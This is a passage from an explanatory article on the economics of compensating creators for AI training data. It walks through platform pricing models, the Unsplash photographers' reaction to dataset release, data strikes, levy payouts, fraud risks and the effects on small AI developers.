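Now suppose creators can refuse to let the platform train on their work, and those who agree share half the AI revenue equally. The weaker creator can then cover her costs without selling anything. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' pictures to $7, which is more than anyone would pay for hers.

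| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $3.26 | $7.00 |
| Price of an AI picture | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 74 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 474 | 100 |
| AI customers | 453 | 900 |
| Weaker creator's pay, before costs | $120 | $1,350 |
| Stronger creator's pay, before costs | $773 | $1,700 |
| Platform's profit | $3,611 | $3,050 |
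| Consumer surplus | $1,148 | $50 |
| Total surplus | $5,292 | $5,790 |

The weaker creator's sales fall from about 7% of customers to none, while her pay rises elevenfold, from 0.012 to 0.135 in the paper's units. Consumer surplus falls from 0.115 to 0.005. The AI gains customers only because the platform has made the AI's competitors more expensive.

Customers lose almost everything they had gained from using the platform. An AI picture costs exactly what it is worth to them, so buying one leaves them no better off than buying nothing. Total surplus, the combined gain to customers, creators and the platform, still rises by about $500 because the AI suits many customers better. For example, someone who valued a creator's picture at $4 now gets one worth $6, but the platform takes the whole benefit and shares it with the creators.

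If the AI improved until its pictures were worth $8, it would serve every customer, and both creators' only income would be payments for their data. The result is less extreme if the AI is hard to use. In the example, the weaker creator would make sales again if getting the right picture from the AI took more than about $4.80 worth of effort.

The creators' gain depends heavily on the rate. Luo and colleagues give creators the same share of AI revenue as of their own sales, and leave different shares to later research. Suppose the platform kept the prices in the right-hand column but paid creators only 5% of AI revenue. The AI brings in $5,400, so each of the two creators would get $135. That is enough for the weaker one to keep supplying data despite having no customers. The stronger one would earn a total of $485, well below the $773 she earned without compensation. The platform's profit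 would be $5,480.

A low rate could therefore be worse for creators as a group than no payment, and a platform might offer it even if no law required it. At these prices, the stronger creator would need about 16% of AI revenue to earn what she did before.

The model leaves out advertising. Most YouTube viewers pay nothing, so YouTube can't push them towards AI videos by raising the price of creators' videos, though it might achieve something similar by changing what it recommends. The model also has only one platform, which sells both the creators' work and the AI's. A chatbot company that scrapes blogs has no blog sales to protect, so bloggers have no such protection to lose if the company pays them.

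The weaker creator has bargaining power because she can withdraw her data. Luo and colleagues accept that a platform with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect her sales, even without compensation. They also treat the quality of each creator's work as fixed, so the model can't predict whether creators would keep making good pictures if nobody bought them.

### A bonus for work that people want

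*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In its model, the platform doesn't own the AI. Any creator can make work with AI for free or by hand at a cost, and the platform can't tell which they did. The platform earns money when people respond to what they see, so it is more like an advertising platform than Luo and colleagues' picture shop is.

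The AI tends to produce too much of some kinds of work and too little of others, so viewers with unusual tastes find less to enjoy and the platform itself earns less. Chaimanowong proposes a flat bonus for every piece of work that earns more than a set amount, whether or not a person made it.

Suppose a handmade picture in a neglected style costs $3 to make and earns $4, a profit of $1. An AI picture costs nothing and earns $2 on average, so creators use AI. The platform then offers a $1.50 bonus for any picture that earns at least $4. A handmade picture now makes a profit of $2.50. If one AI picture in ten qualifies, the average profit on an AI picture is $2.15, so working by hand pays better.

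In Chaimanowong's model, a well-chosen bonus increases the platform's profit as well as the amount of human work. If that is right, platforms should want to pay it, and a law would be unnecessary. But the bonus rewards popular new work, so a programmer whose old forum answers helped train a chatbot would get nothing for them.

Payment also has opposite effects on creators' sales in the two models. A platform that sells its own AI pictures can profit from replacing creators, but one that depends on varied human work has a reason to support them.

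### How photographers reacted to AI training

Contributors can also respond by sharing less. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues studied this on Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train AI. The photographers received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

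Unsplash took the 25,000 pictures from a longer list of suitable ones, in an order that had little to do with their age or popularity. Peukert and colleagues could therefore compare 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset to 3,754 whose suitable pictures were all left out.

The selected photographers had uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. After the release, their monthly uploads fell by 1.1, or 38%, relative to the other group. Those with one picture in the dataset cut back by 22%, and those with several by 45%. Those who advertised that they were available for hire reduced their uploads by 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The overall reduction grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when powerful image generators became widely available.

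Some of the fall may have another cause, since very active photographers may have more room to slow down than the comparison group, who had uploaded only about one picture a month. But the gap between the groups had been steady for 18 months before the release and narrowed immediately afterwards.

Few people left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the selected photographers' accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8% of the others. The researchers could also follow the Instagram accounts of a smaller group. Posting there did not change, so these photographers had not given up photography.

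We can't tell from the study whether payment would have prevented the fall, because nobody was paid. The selected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a later service that pays contributors, which hints that payment might have helped. But Unsplash+ also forbids AI training, and some may have joined for that reason instead.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole site for commercial AI training would have cut new uploads by 39%. So AI companies that need a steady supply of new work have a selfish reason to treat contributors well.

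### Could contributors go on strike?

The Unsplash photographers acted separately, whereas a data union would try to turn the same reaction into bargaining power. In the earlier example of a model trained on 10 billion pages, a boycott of half the pages would cost the company only 15 cents for each page withheld, little more than the 11 cents it loses when a single page is withheld. A boycott of every page would cost it a dollar a page.

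So a union of all kinds of contributors would gain little power until nearly everyone had joined, and the last people to join would have the most to gain by selling separately.

Strikers also have trouble taking back what they have already shared. Pictures in the Unsplash dataset were slightly more likely to remain on the site than the comparison pictures, even though their owners uploaded less. A company that has trained on a picture keeps what the model learned. A strike would therefore hurt a company most if it needed new material every day, such as local news.

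Platforms can also resist. In June 2023 volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to protest against new charges for apps that used the site's data. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and most communities reopened. In the United States, self-employed creators who agree on prices also risk being treated as a cartel under competition law.

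### Tiny payments

Critics of compulsory payment say that most people would receive almost nothing. Suppose AI companies earned €20 billion a year from selling access to models in the EU and paid a 5% levy, or €1 billion. If libraries and similar bodies received 30%, €700 million would remain. About 8 million people work in Europe's creative and cultural sector, according to the European Parliament. An equal split would give each worker €87.50 a year, and sharing the money among all 450 million Europeans would give them about €1.60 each.

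Supporters can answer that the money need not be split equally. A photographer with a large archive might receive several hundred euros, which would matter to someone with a low income. The fund could also pay for things that individual contributors can't. A tenth of the €300 million for libraries and similar bodies would be several times what Wikimedia Enterprise earns in a year, and Wikipedia could use it without paying editors by the word. The commons levy proposed for Wikipedia is based on the same reasoning.

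This is a good answer for volunteers, who might find a payment of €1.60 insulting. It works less well for an illustrator who has lost $15,000 a year. No levy at these rates would replace that income, and she may need help finding other work more than she needs a royalty.

### Administration and fraud

Someone also has to decide who gets the money. Copyright in Europe arises without registration, so there is no complete list of owners, and many web pages don't name their author. If checking a claim costs €5, it makes sense to check a novelist's claim for €500 but not a blogger's for €1.60. A fund could require people to register and set a minimum payment, as YouTube does, but that would exclude many of the small contributors its supporters want to help.

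Methods that estimate each work's effect on a model require too much computing and are too unreliable to use for millions of people. Simpler rules can lead to very different payments. In Luo and colleagues' example, an equal split gives the weaker creator $1,350, but dividing the same money by how much each creator improves the AI gives her $900. If her pictures hardly improved it, her payment under the second rule might not cover her costs, and she would then leave.

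Payment by volume is easy to calculate, but it is also easy to cheat, a problem Chaimanowong raises with funds like Shutterstock's. At the earlier assumed price of $10 for a million AI-written words, 500 articles of 2,000 words each would cost a fraudster $10. A fund that paid 10 cents an article would pay $50 for them.

A fund can limit fraud by paying only for work that attracts a real audience, as Chaimanowong's bonus does. Swindlers would then have to fake the audience, which they already do on music services, so the fund would need checks like Deezer's. Paying for past training is less vulnerable to fraud, because nobody can add an article today to a dataset that a company collected in 2023. The fund would still have to make companies reveal what those datasets contained.

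### Small developers

If every company had to negotiate its own licences, the richest AI developers would gain an advantage. Google already has a licence to use YouTube's videos and can afford $60 million a year for Reddit's posts. A start-up with annual revenue of €1 million could not pay that much, and might have to train on worse data or close.

A levy on revenue would be easier on new companies. At 5%, the start-up would pay €50,000, and Google would pay in proportion to its sales, regardless of what its contracts with uploaders allowed. Open Future would also exempt research and models released under open-source licences, until somebody sold access to them. It consulted two European AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already made its own proposal for a levy. Mistral's proposal may have been self-interested, since a levy that ended opt-outs would give it legal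 access to data that its larger American rivals can more easily afford to license.

Under the exemption, a large company could avoid the levy by releasing a model for free and earning money from advertising around it instead of selling access. Open Future says the treatment of open models still needs work. If the levy counted only sales of model access, Google could owe little for the AI summaries that take readers away from websites, because people use the summaries for free. The proposal leaves retrieval to separate licences, so a recipe blogger who has lost readers to those summaries would still have to negotiate with Google herself.
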